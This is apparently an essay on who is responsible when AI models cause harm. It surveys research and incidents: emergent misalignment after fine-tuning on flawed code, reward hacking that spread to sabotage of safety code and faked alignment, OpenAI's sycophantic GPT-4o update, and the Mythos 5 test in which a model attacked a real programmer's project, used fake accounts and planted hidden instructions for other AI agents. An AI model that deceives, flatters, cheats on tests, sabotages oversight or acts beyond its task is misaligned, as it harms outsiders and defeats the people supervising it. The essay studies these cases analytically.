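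The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who said they were bored. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

A comparison model was trained on the same flawed code, but with the user explaining that they needed it for a class on computer security. This model did not develop the broader misconduct, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. The effect apparently depended on the context, which determined whether the flaws served the user or tricked them.

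The team found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible experimental results would be, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. If a company had fine-tuned a model on careless code in 2024 and the model had then told a customer to take an overdose, the advice would have depended on the company's choice of data. But hardly anyone could have foreseen it, so the situation would have been much closer to the surprise case than to the shortcut case.

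A model's training before fine-tuning also affects how it behaves afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that internal signals in a model before narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. None of the learning schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well and clearly left the model better behaved. In the retraining case, the debt-collection firm's transcripts may set off the bad conduct, while the original developer's work influences where else it appears. If the firm's model began giving customers dangerous medical advice as well as threatening them, the advice would depend on both companies' choices, and the firm would not have intended it.

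### How a model can learn to cheat without learning worse

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study that comes close to the shortcut case. Its researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew were open to cheating. Researchers call this cheating reward hacking, because the model earns the reward without doing the work.

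The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do things that no one had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users in tests, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Standard safety training made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

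The researchers then kept the tasks and rewards the same but added a line to the model's instructions during training, saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

The textbook formula for reinforcement learning given at the start includes the reward but not the developer's reasons for giving it. The added line, however, is part of x, the task that the model receives. It changes what training strengthens from cheating in response to a request for honest work to cheating in response to permission to cheat, and the latter seems to generalise less badly. A developer's attitude to cheating can therefore affect the model, but only if the developer puts it into the training material, so a disapproving memo in the company's files would have no effect.

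For the same reason, the reward is an incomplete record of what a developer taught. Two companies could use the same tasks and rewards and produce models with very different characters, and an investigator who asked only for the rewards would miss the difference.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real training environments where models had cheated or could have. (An environment is a set of tasks and the software that runs and scores them.) In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its enclosure, attacked other organisations' systems and, to satisfy an automatic grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Comparing a model before and after one stage of training is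 the most direct evidence a developer can produce that the model's conduct depends on that stage, and few outsiders could run such an experiment.

### What publication does to foreseeability

Each of these studies reduces what later developers can reasonably claim not to have known. Before 2025, the developer in the shortcut case could have argued more plausibly that it had risked only cheating on programming tests. Since Anthropic's study, a company that knowingly trains a model on tasks open to cheating has had warning that the model may also misbehave in other ways and in other kinds of work.

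Publishing a fix can also make a harm avoidable. Once it is known that adding a line telling the model that cheating is acceptable removes most of the wider misconduct, a developer can no longer argue that nobody knew of an alternative. If it leaves the line out, it needs a reason. It might have a good one, since the line could have bad effects in some other setting.

Not every paper puts developers on notice. Researchers publish far more about AI than any company can read, and many results come from small models or artificial tasks. It would be unfair to expect a ten-person firm that fine-tunes a model for its own shop to follow the field as closely as OpenAI or Anthropic. A sensible standard would be what a careful company of that kind, doing that kind of training, would have known. It would also allow for timing, since a company is less likely to know about a paper in the first four weeks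 after it appears than in the following year.

A developer's own records are usually better evidence than the literature. Anthropic discloses in its August 2026 post that it discarded three days of training in February after the model had begun to cheat, for example by piling on disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in over 10% of the environments in use. Some flawed environments stayed in training too long because human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automatic warnings. Someone could cite these facts as evidence that Anthropic took the risk seriously, or that it knew its precautions were falling short. Either way, they show that the company had foreseen harm of this general kind.

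A rule based only on what a developer actually knew would reward companies that never study their own mistakes. They could sincerely plead ignorance, while a company that does study its mistakes makes its later ones more foreseeable. A rule based on what a developer should have known removes much of this advantage, because it is careless for a large developer not to look for a well-known problem.

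### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised nearly everything they said. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was also confirming people's doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to please at the expense of truth or good advice. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and published a fuller explanation in early May.

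OpenAI traced the problem mainly to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company judged that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This mechanism is plausible because people often give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. Restoring the earlier version removed the excess flattery, which shows that it depended on something in the update.

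Some of the explanation lay outside training. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Before the rollback, the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. The model's set-up therefore affected how much it flattered users, and OpenAI was responsible for that set-up too, because it was both developer and deployer.

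OpenAI did not establish how much each change contributed. The update combined user feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The harm may have arisen only from the combination, in which case testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed it. OpenAI did not publish a set of retrained models, each with one change left out, which would have been the way to find out.

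The general risk was foreseeable. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that training on human preferences can encourage such answers. Closer to the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to good scores and a trial in which users seemed to like the model than to the testers' concerns. It later called this decision wrong.

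OpenAI also had a feasible alternative, which was to delay the update and test for flattery. It did not want the model to flatter people, and its published guidelines told the model not to. But OpenAI can't rely on Aquinas's example of the disobedient servant, because its own training rewarded the flattery. If the model encouraged someone to make a ruinous decision, the harm could count as OpenAI's act on the same terms as the damaged records in the shortcut case, provided that the company was reckless. Whether it was reckless or merely negligent depends on how seriously its staff took the testers' unease, which isn't clear from the published account.

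### What the British test of Mythos 5 established

The break-in attempts at AISI in July 2026 have received much closer study. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released the month before, made most of them. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

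In the worst run, the model found a real programmer's project on the public internet and submitted a malicious change to the code. It then created fake accounts to pressure the programmer to accept the change, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. During the attempt, which failed, the model described the programmer as a simulated character in the exercise.

On that description, the fault might lie entirely with the set-up if the test had misled the model into thinking that everyone was fictional. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's own researchers checked this by returning the model to the moment before the attack in a simulation with no internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

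Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. In the original run, this summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly suggested that real people were simulated. The researchers first replaced those words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the programmer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each level. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

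After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered correctly that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications, it continued attacking in every run. It usually stopped only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it continued in three of 25 runs. The model attacked without the misleading words in the summary, so those words cannot be the whole explanation.

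The model's arguments for thinking the programmer fictional were also poor. When asked whether the programmer was real, in 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence against this, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world around it was fake. It also argued that no responsible examiner would let it attack a stranger, so the target could not be a stranger. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that it favours whatever conclusion would let the model finish its task.

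### Separating the model from the set-up

The test set-up still contributed a good deal. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that nobody had told the models not to use it. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents at other organisations was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring."

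To see how much depended on the model, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
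| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Since the exercises were the same, the differences must come from the models, and so from how their developers made them. Together, the two experiments show that the attacks depended on both organisations' choices, and neither was the sole cause. Adding an explicit prohibition cut the attack rate from 100% to 12% with the same model, and changing the model cut it from 60% to zero on the same exercises.

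The table is weaker evidence about how well the other models behave. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, which was true in these simulations. Opus 4.8 ran out of room in 153 of 200 runs, so its figure might have been higher in longer tests. Mythos 5 mentioned that the exercise might be a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and may have behaved better because they suspected a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic differ on this point, with improved training as the alternative explanation.

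### The missing training choice

No one has yet identified the training choice that made Mythos 5 behave this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, because those models complete more tasks. They call their evidence indirect, since AISI had no detailed information about Anthropic's training.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during another organisation's tests. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic searched its training data and earlier models for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. The reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the rewards having directly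 encouraged it. Adding more training environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it.

The invented example suggests one reason such a search might fail. If several parts of the training were each enough to produce the habit, removing any one of them would change little, and there would be no single root cause to find. The habit could also have come from pretraining, since people often reason in this self-serving way and models learn from what people write. Or the search may have missed something. Anthropic has a stake in the answer, so the independent review it has commissioned from METR will be valuable if METR gets enough access to the training records.

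Foreseeability is a little easier to assess. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, October 2025) had reported that reinforcement learning can produce motivated reasoning, with models inventing plausible justifications for breaking their instructions. Anthropic had also described milder forms of both the biased reasoning and the recklessness in reports on earlier models. But its tests before release gave little warning of how severe they would be. In its launch report, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but Mythos 5 later tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's exercises, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had never tested with a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution.

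AISI could also have foreseen the risk of an attack on a stranger, even if not the fake accounts, because it had asked a model to hack, removed the safeguards and connected the model to the internet. It could have kept the exercise offline or watched it in real time, and it has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

Neither organisation wanted anyone outside the exercise attacked. By the standard reached in earlier sections, neither deceived the programmer, because deception requires a purpose that neither had. If the malicious code had gone through and wrecked someone's computer, the damage could have been AISI's act, Anthropic's or both, depending on who had been reckless. The case against AISI would rest on a few decisions that everyone can now identify. Nobody has yet found the training choice behind the model's behaviour, so nobody can say whether Anthropic had a feasible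 alternative to it. The case against Anthropic would therefore have to rest on its general knowledge of the risk and its decision to supply the model for such tests.

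## Whether the system itself can be the author

On the accounts so far, two acts have no human author. In the shortcut case, the developer may have damaged the customer's records, but neither company falsified them. In the surprise case, nobody at either company deceived the two managers. If the models did not do these things either, the entries became false without anyone falsifying them, and the managers were misinformed without anyone deceiving them.

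### Acting, owning an act and deserving blame

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states that work as goals, and can act on its goals in light of what it represents. A fox that raids a henhouse is an agent in roughly this sense, since it wants food, has learned where the hens are, and acts accordingly. We don't have to think the fox wicked to say that it killed the hens.

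An act can also belong to someone in a deeper sense, by expressing what they value. The philosopher Gary Watson called this attributability. As Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Watson distinguished it from accountability, which requires that others could fairly impose sanctions for the act. A five-year-old boy who keeps tormenting his sister may be showing what he cares about, but his parents would be wrong to treat him like an adult who did the same.

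David Shoemaker added answerability as a further kind of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). Suppose a colleague reads your private letters. You might conclude that he is a nosy person, ask him what he thought justified it, or resent how little he cared about you. The first response assesses his character (attributability), the second his judgment (answerability) and the third his regard for others (accountability), according to a review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Someone can be open to one response and not to another. Angela Smith (2012) replied to Shoemaker's article by defending a unified account of responsibility. Even if Smith is right about people, a model might have some of the relevant capacities and lack others.

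Attribution, in the sense used here, requires less than Watson's attributability. A fox that kills hens is the author of the killing whether or not it has values. A model could therefore be the author of an act even if the act expresses no values of the model's own and the model deserves no blame for it. Lying and falsifying require more than killing hens does, because the agent must have information that something is untrue and aim to get it accepted anyway, but these requirements still concern only the agent's goals and information.

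### Who beat Kasparov?

In 1996 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of a match that Kasparov went on to win. In *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), republished by the MIT Press Reader as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Dennett credits Deep Blue with winning that game, because its designers did not find the winning moves. At one point Deep Blue took a stray pawn while Kasparov was attacking its king, which Dennett thinks one of the designers, Murray Campbell, would never have dared to consider. Dennett accepts that we may congratulate the designers, but he compares them to Kasparov's teachers, whom we might equally congratulate even though Kasparov himself won the match.

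IBM's engineers wanted their machine to win, built it to win and entered it in a match. If they did not beat Kasparov, it is not obvious why we should say that the developer in the sales case misled the customer. The difference is that beating someone at chess requires finding better moves, which the engineers did not do, whereas misleading someone takes no particular skill, and a shop can do it with a false label. The machine beat Kasparov, and the engineers brought about his defeat by means of it. In the same way, the model can have told the lie about the warranty while the developer misled the customer by means of the model.

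Today's models give us much more behavior to explain in terms of goals than Deep Blue did. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal did so after failing to get data from another health body. In the British test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's project, then created fake accounts to press him to accept it. The fake accounts are hard to explain without supposing that the model had the goal of getting him to accept the code and had information about how to do that.

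For Dennett, a system is intentional if we can reliably predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List treats such success only as good evidence that a system has these states, since it might be predictable in this way without them. A sceptic could raise this doubt about language models, which have learned from human writing to produce the kind of text an agent would produce. The doubt is serious for a model that merely describes its plans, but weaker for one that carries them out over many steps and changes course when something fails.

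A mountain guide's destination changes with each client, but the guide is still trying to reach it. A model's goals change with its instructions in the same way, so this gives the sceptic little reason to deny that the model pursues goals. Models used as agents therefore plausibly qualify as agents in List's sense. The case is weaker for a model that answers a single question and stops.

### Values and reasons

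It is less clear that a model's acts express values of its own. The best evidence that they do is that some of its tendencies are stable, as character traits are in a person. In AISI's hacking exercises, models given identical tasks differed greatly in how often they attacked outsiders. The model that Anthropic trained on tasks it could cheat on also sabotaged safety research, though nobody had rewarded it for that.

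But Watson's attributability also concerns where someone stands, and there may be no fact about where a model stands. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 usually judged, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside its task, once the researchers had made clear that the programmer was real. It went on attacking regardless. A person who did this might be weak-willed or insincere, and we could often find out which by seeing whether they were ashamed afterwards or tried to do better. We have no comparable way of telling whether the model's judgment or its attack reflects what it values, or whether it values anything. (That someone engineered its values is a separate objection, and bears more on whether the model deserves blame.)

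List holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make and act on judgments about right and wrong, has the information it needs to judge its options, and controls which one it takes. Many corporations qualify, in his view, because they have compliance departments and ethics committees, and because outsiders can challenge them with reasons. List thought in 2021 that existing AI systems might not yet meet these conditions, but he saw no obstacle in principle to AI systems meeting them. Since then, models have become fluent in moral discussion, and many people would find a current model easier to reason with than a large corporation.

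Mythos 5 seems to have responded much better to an order than to the reason behind it. Clarifying that the programmer was an uninvolved human did not stop it from attacking, but a heading with an instruction not to attack usually did. This is evidence about one model in one kind of task. Newer Anthropic models rarely attacked at all, although they may have suspected they were being tested.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent must have feelings to be a fit target of blame. Dennett's other example is HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills four of its spaceship's crew after two of the astronauts discuss disconnecting it. Dennett points out that criminal law requires a guilty mind, not a capacity for remorse, so lacking emotions does not excuse a killer. In his view, a responsible agent needs to be able to form beliefs and desires about its own beliefs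 and desires, and to be moved by reasons. He then considers whether HAL could be excused on other grounds, including insanity, duress and brainwashing. On his account, training becomes brainwashing when it leaves the agent unable to think for itself.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, sets a much higher standard. He argues that to hold someone responsible is to treat them as a proper object of punishment, and that punishment must make its object suffer. A machine's suffering would have to be real enough that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, similarly require that other people's reactions can affect the agent mentally or physically, and they think no present system meets this requirement.

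Dennett seems right that guilt does not depend on feeling guilty. But blaming someone also presupposes that they can take the blame in. A rebuke during a conversation normally leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model has learned nothing from it when the next customer uses it. The developer can retrain the model, but that resembles repairing it more than persuading it. These are good reasons not to blame current models, even for someone unsure whether they have feelings.

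### Matthias's argument

If the model is not a fit target of blame and its developer could not foresee the harm, there may be nobody left to blame. Andreas Matthias, a computer programmer who became a philosopher, introduced the term "responsibility gap" for this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument runs:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
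2. People control a machine only if they can predict what it will do.
3. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do.
4. So they do not control it, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible for what it does.

Matthias argued that we must either stop using such machines, which is unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap. Nearly two decades later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that the problem still had no accepted solution.

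Ordinary products show the connection between control and prediction. If you burn your house down while using a candle normally, you are responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Instructions transfer control to the user by describing what the product will do, and nobody can write such instructions for a machine that changes as it learns. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had altered its own settings since installation.

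Unlike that lift, current language models usually keep the same weights after release, so a developer can test exactly what it will supply. The developer cannot predict each answer, because users will put the model in far more situations than anyone can test, but it can often learn how frequently the model does a certain kind of thing.

A developer can have a kind of control over a model's conduct without being able to predict each act. Suppose tests show that a model falsifies three ledgers in every 100, and that training with a different reward would reduce this to three in 10,000. The developer releases the worse version to 1,000 customers with one ledger each. It does not know whose accounts will be false, but it should expect about 30 false ledgers, where the better version would most likely have produced none. The developer controlled that risk, so it cannot excuse itself by saying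 it did not know which customers would suffer.

In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors. But people are responsible for many risks without being certain of the outcome. A surgeon who operates drunk, for example, is responsible for the risk to his patients even though he cannot predict which of them will die.

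Another of Matthias's own examples illustrates control over risk. The designers of a system that detects lung cancer make it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. They choose which kind of mistake will be more common without predicting any individual diagnosis. Matthias regards them as blameless because they did the best they could. He may be right, but then they are excused because they took care, not because they lacked control.

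A narrower argument still holds. If a careful developer could not have discovered that its model had a certain tendency, it did not control even the risk of harm from it. Matthias's conclusion then follows for that harm, as far as blame is concerned, but not for every harm that a learning machine causes.

### Gaps that people arrange

Some critics reject the requirement of control. Johnson's *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2014) reports two such groups. One cites strict liability, under which people are liable for outcomes they could not control. The other argues that engineers have a professional duty to answer for risky products. However, strict liability does not fill the gap that worries most philosophers, because it makes someone pay without making them blameworthy. Matthias invites the appeal to strict liability by explicitly treating moral and legal responsibility together.

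Johnson's own objection is that a gap would result from human decisions, not from the technology. People would have to build and accept machines that nobody fully understands, and then also accept that nobody will answer for what those machines do. The first decision does not commit them to the second. Johnson treats accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to others, who may question and judge it. Society creates such relationships through laws, professional codes and expectations, and can create them for AI.

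Companies have since released models whose individual outputs they cannot predict, so people have largely made the first decision. Johnson is right that the second remains open, but a society can only decide who must explain, pay or repair, and its decision cannot make a careful person guilty. A court that punished an engineer for a tendency that no reasonable test would have revealed would be making the engineer a scapegoat, and the gap would remain.

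Daniel Tigard goes further in his 2021 article *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that our practices of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new technologies. After an AI accident, people can usually demand explanations, correct the system or compensate the victims. But none of this provides someone who deserves blame, which is what Matthias thought was missing.

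Part of the dispute is about which kind of responsibility is missing. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish the gap in culpability that Matthias described from three others. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to her patient. Citizens may be unable to get an explanation for an official decision made with the help of a private company's software. Engineers may not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or may not feel moved by it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also observe that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in culpability long before machine learning.

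Distinguishing these gaps shows how much a careful company can do after an accident like the one in the surprise case. It can keep records, explain what happened, and make sure its staff treat the model's conduct as their responsibility. Even if this closes the other gaps, the gap in culpability may remain.

Not every unanswered question about responsibility is a gap. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of stepping on chewing gum in the street, where somebody is to blame for dropping it but you will never know who. Similarly, nobody has found the training choice that made Mythos 5 behave as it did, but someone may still have made a careless one.

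### Killer robots and child soldiers

Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The system has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did the same would be tried for a war crime.

Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, or the machine itself could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, and in any case an autonomous system can make choices they did not predict or encourage. Sparrow thinks that the more the machine chooses, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible. The officer's position therefore differs from that of someone who fires artillery and accepts that a shell may go astray, because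 a shell doesn't choose its target. The machine cannot be held responsible because it cannot be punished. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow compares a machine to a child soldier to explain how it could prevent others from being responsible without being responsible itself. A child soldier makes real decisions, so his commander does not fully control him, but the child is too young to understand the moral significance of what he does. According to Sparrow, nobody is responsible when such children kill civilians.

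The comparison supports the opposite conclusion. If a commander arms a ten-year-old and sends him into a village to kill, we readily say that the commander killed the villagers. On Hart and Honoré's principle, only a free and informed choice by a responsible person would normally break the causal link between the commander and the deaths, and the child is excused because he cannot make such a choice. A being that understands too little to be responsible for its acts therefore cannot relieve anyone else of responsibility for them. So the middle position that Sparrow describes does not excuse the people who deployed the child or the machine.

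This does not make the commander the author of everything the child does. If the child shoots a friend over a stolen blanket, the commander was reckless but did not intend the death. The officer who launches the aircraft may likewise be innocent of a war crime if nothing in the aircraft's record suggested it might attack people who had surrendered. But the officer's excuse is then ignorance, as it would be with a defective shell, and the machine's autonomy does not strengthen that excuse.

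### Answering without fault

Sparrow's best point is that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know why the deaths happened and who will answer for them. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that people cannot make themselves liable to blame and punishment by volunteering to take responsibility, but can make themselves answerable, before or after the harm. This distinction is sound. A woman who offers to go to prison for her brother's burglary is not guilty of it, and a judge who accepted the offer would be punishing an innocent person. But she could promise to meet the victims, find out what happened and tell them.

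Trystan Goetze, also in 2022, defended the stronger view that computing professionals are morally required to take responsibility for the systems they design, even if they are not to blame for the harm. Suppose your oak tree, which an expert declared healthy last month, comes down in a storm and wrecks your neighbour's greenhouse. You did nothing wrong, but your neighbour could fairly resent it if you said the damage was no concern of yours. You should go round, explain that you had the tree inspected, and help to clear up the glass.

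A developer has a closer connection to its model than a homeowner has to a tree that came with the house. It also knows things about the model that nobody else can find out. So even a developer that is not at fault should explain how it trained and tested the model, and say what it will change. This differs from Shoemaker's answerability, which concerns an agent's own judgment in acting, because the developer is answering for an act that was not its own, without admitting to being its author.

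### Corporations and algorithms

If a model can be the author of an act without being appropriate to blame for it, "the model did it" can be true without lessening anyone's responsibility. Knowing that the model did it may also be useful. For example, when an auditor finds false entries and learns that the model made them, a night clerk is no longer a suspect, and other customers know to check their own records.

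List defends a more ambitious position by comparing AI systems to corporations. A corporation can act on goals that none of its members holds, and it can be wrong to attribute what it does to any of them. People are responsible for a corporation's act only if they had a suitable role in it, such as carrying it out, authorising it or designing the organisation. The same holds for an AI system and its operators, owners and developers. If their combined responsibility is less than a human wrongdoer would have had, there is a gap. List would like to close it by making the system itself responsible where it is capable of that.

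List borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the law held no individual responsible to a fitting extent. List thinks that treating the company as a responsible agent might have avoided this. Lauwaert and Oimann discuss the same disaster and see no gap in responsibility. A crew member went to sleep with the doors open, somebody else failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light for the captain. Lauwaert and Oimann think several people were to blame, and that the difficulty was working out how much each was to blame.

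Whoever is right about the ferry, a model differs from a ferry company in what happens once we hold it responsible. A ferry company has money and a licence to lose, and people whose jobs depend on both, so they will take a fine seriously. A model owns nothing, so a fine would fall on whoever paid it. Even if the law required the model to have its own money, a company could give it only the minimum.

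To guard against this danger, List proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if the systems, or people who legally represent them, are fit to be held responsible, so that nobody escapes responsibility by saying "the algorithm did it". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, objects that requiring "moral" AI would be too onerous, and that an agreement to transfer liability fills a gap only if there is already an independent justification for holding the group responsible. The second objection fits the earlier point about blank cheques, since a contract can settle who pays but cannot put anyone at fault who wasn't already.

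The main objection to saying that the model did it is practical. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC thinks that talking about AI agents as people is a way of shielding companies, and the experiment with mock jurors gives his worry some support. Even if it is true that the model did it, saying so can mislead people who assume that responsibility is a fixed amount to be shared out.

But refusing to mention the model's part can help companies too. If a prosecutor says that the developer in the shortcut case falsified the accounts, the developer can truthfully deny it and may win. It is harder to answer the accusation that the model falsified the accounts because the developer recklessly trained it to cheat. The objection is therefore a good one against saying only that the model did it. Also saying what the developer and deployer did prevents the misunderstanding.

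### The model as a candidate in the four cases

The assistant in the sales case told the lie, and the developer misled the customer through it. If the assistant had the correct warranty terms and gave a false answer to close the sale, it lied in the modest sense that requires only goals and information. If it had no information about water damage and said whatever would sell, it was closer to bluffing. In both versions, the developer misled the customer and deserves the blame.

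In the shortcut case, the model falsified the entries. It had the original figures and changed them so that the totals would agree. Someone who denies that models have goals must say that nobody falsified the accounts. That position is coherent, but it makes it hard to explain why the figures changed in such an orderly way. There is no responsibility gap, because the developer had warning and is to blame for the model's tendency, and also for the damage if the developer was reckless.

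In the retraining case, the debt-collection firm's version of the model threatened a debtor with arrest, which the original model does not do. Reporting that "the model" made the threat could be unfair to the original developer, since readers will probably recognise only the name of the model it released. If the firm wanted threats, it threatened the debtor through its version. If it wanted only firmness, the threat was the model's act, and the firm is to blame if it ignored an obvious risk.

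The surprise case is harder because its facts don't specify what information the model had when it wrote to the two managers. If it had a record of carrying out one order and not the other, and told each manager what would satisfy them, it deceived the manager whose order it had ignored. If it had lost track of what it had done and each message was a bad guess, it made a mistake and deceived nobody. An investigator could rerun the night's events with both managers copied into every message. If the model then reported the conflict, it had probably been tailoring its answers originally to what each manager could check.

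List, adapting a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, holds that there is a responsibility gap if a system that is only minimally an agent does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a human who did the same would have been. A human clerk who knowingly deceived the managers would deserve blame. So if the model deceived them, and the warehouse company was as careful as the developer, there is a responsibility gap. The gap covers only blame, so the developer still has to explain itself, and someone may have to compensate the people who fell ill.

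If the model merely made a mistake, there may be no responsibility gap, since an honest clerk who lost track on a confusing night might not deserve much blame either. The evidence about what the model was doing therefore matters because it shows whether the people who fell ill were victims of a deception for which nobody is to blame, or of an accident.

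## What incident reports should record about who acted

In the surprise case, an investigator can only find out whether the model deceived the two managers if somebody kept its messages, its instructions and a copy of the version that was running that night. The first account of an incident often determines what anyone can establish later. The developer or deployer usually writes that account, and may be describing its own mistakes.

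### Warning, repair and blame

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several purposes for incident reports, including preventing repeats of past harms, discovering new risks and helping insurers estimate them. Courts and regulators also use the reports to decide who should answer for a harm. Workshop slides from NIST, the American standards institute, distinguish incident reporting from information sharing (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Information sharing is continuous and serves collective learning, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body.

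These purposes call for different facts. In the shortcut case, other customers need to hear at once that the model alters ledgers, even if nobody yet knows why. The developer's engineers need to know that it had learned to satisfy checks without doing the work. A court deciding whether the developer was reckless needs to know whether its staff had read the published warnings. Other developers could learn a lot from why a company went ahead despite having read the warnings, but the company's lawyers will want to leave that out. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes safe harbours to overcome this reluctance. These are rules that protect companies from liability arising from their reports.

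Aviation handles the conflict by holding separate inquiries into safety and liability. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international rules on investigating air accidents, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and adds: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Police and courts can still pursue an airline. In the United States, people suing for damages may not use the accident board's report on the probable cause, although they may use its investigators' factual reports. Pilots who report their own inadvertent violations to NASA's confidential scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation was a crime or led to an accident. The founder of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, credits much of aviation's safety record to its practice of analysing and archiving past accidents.

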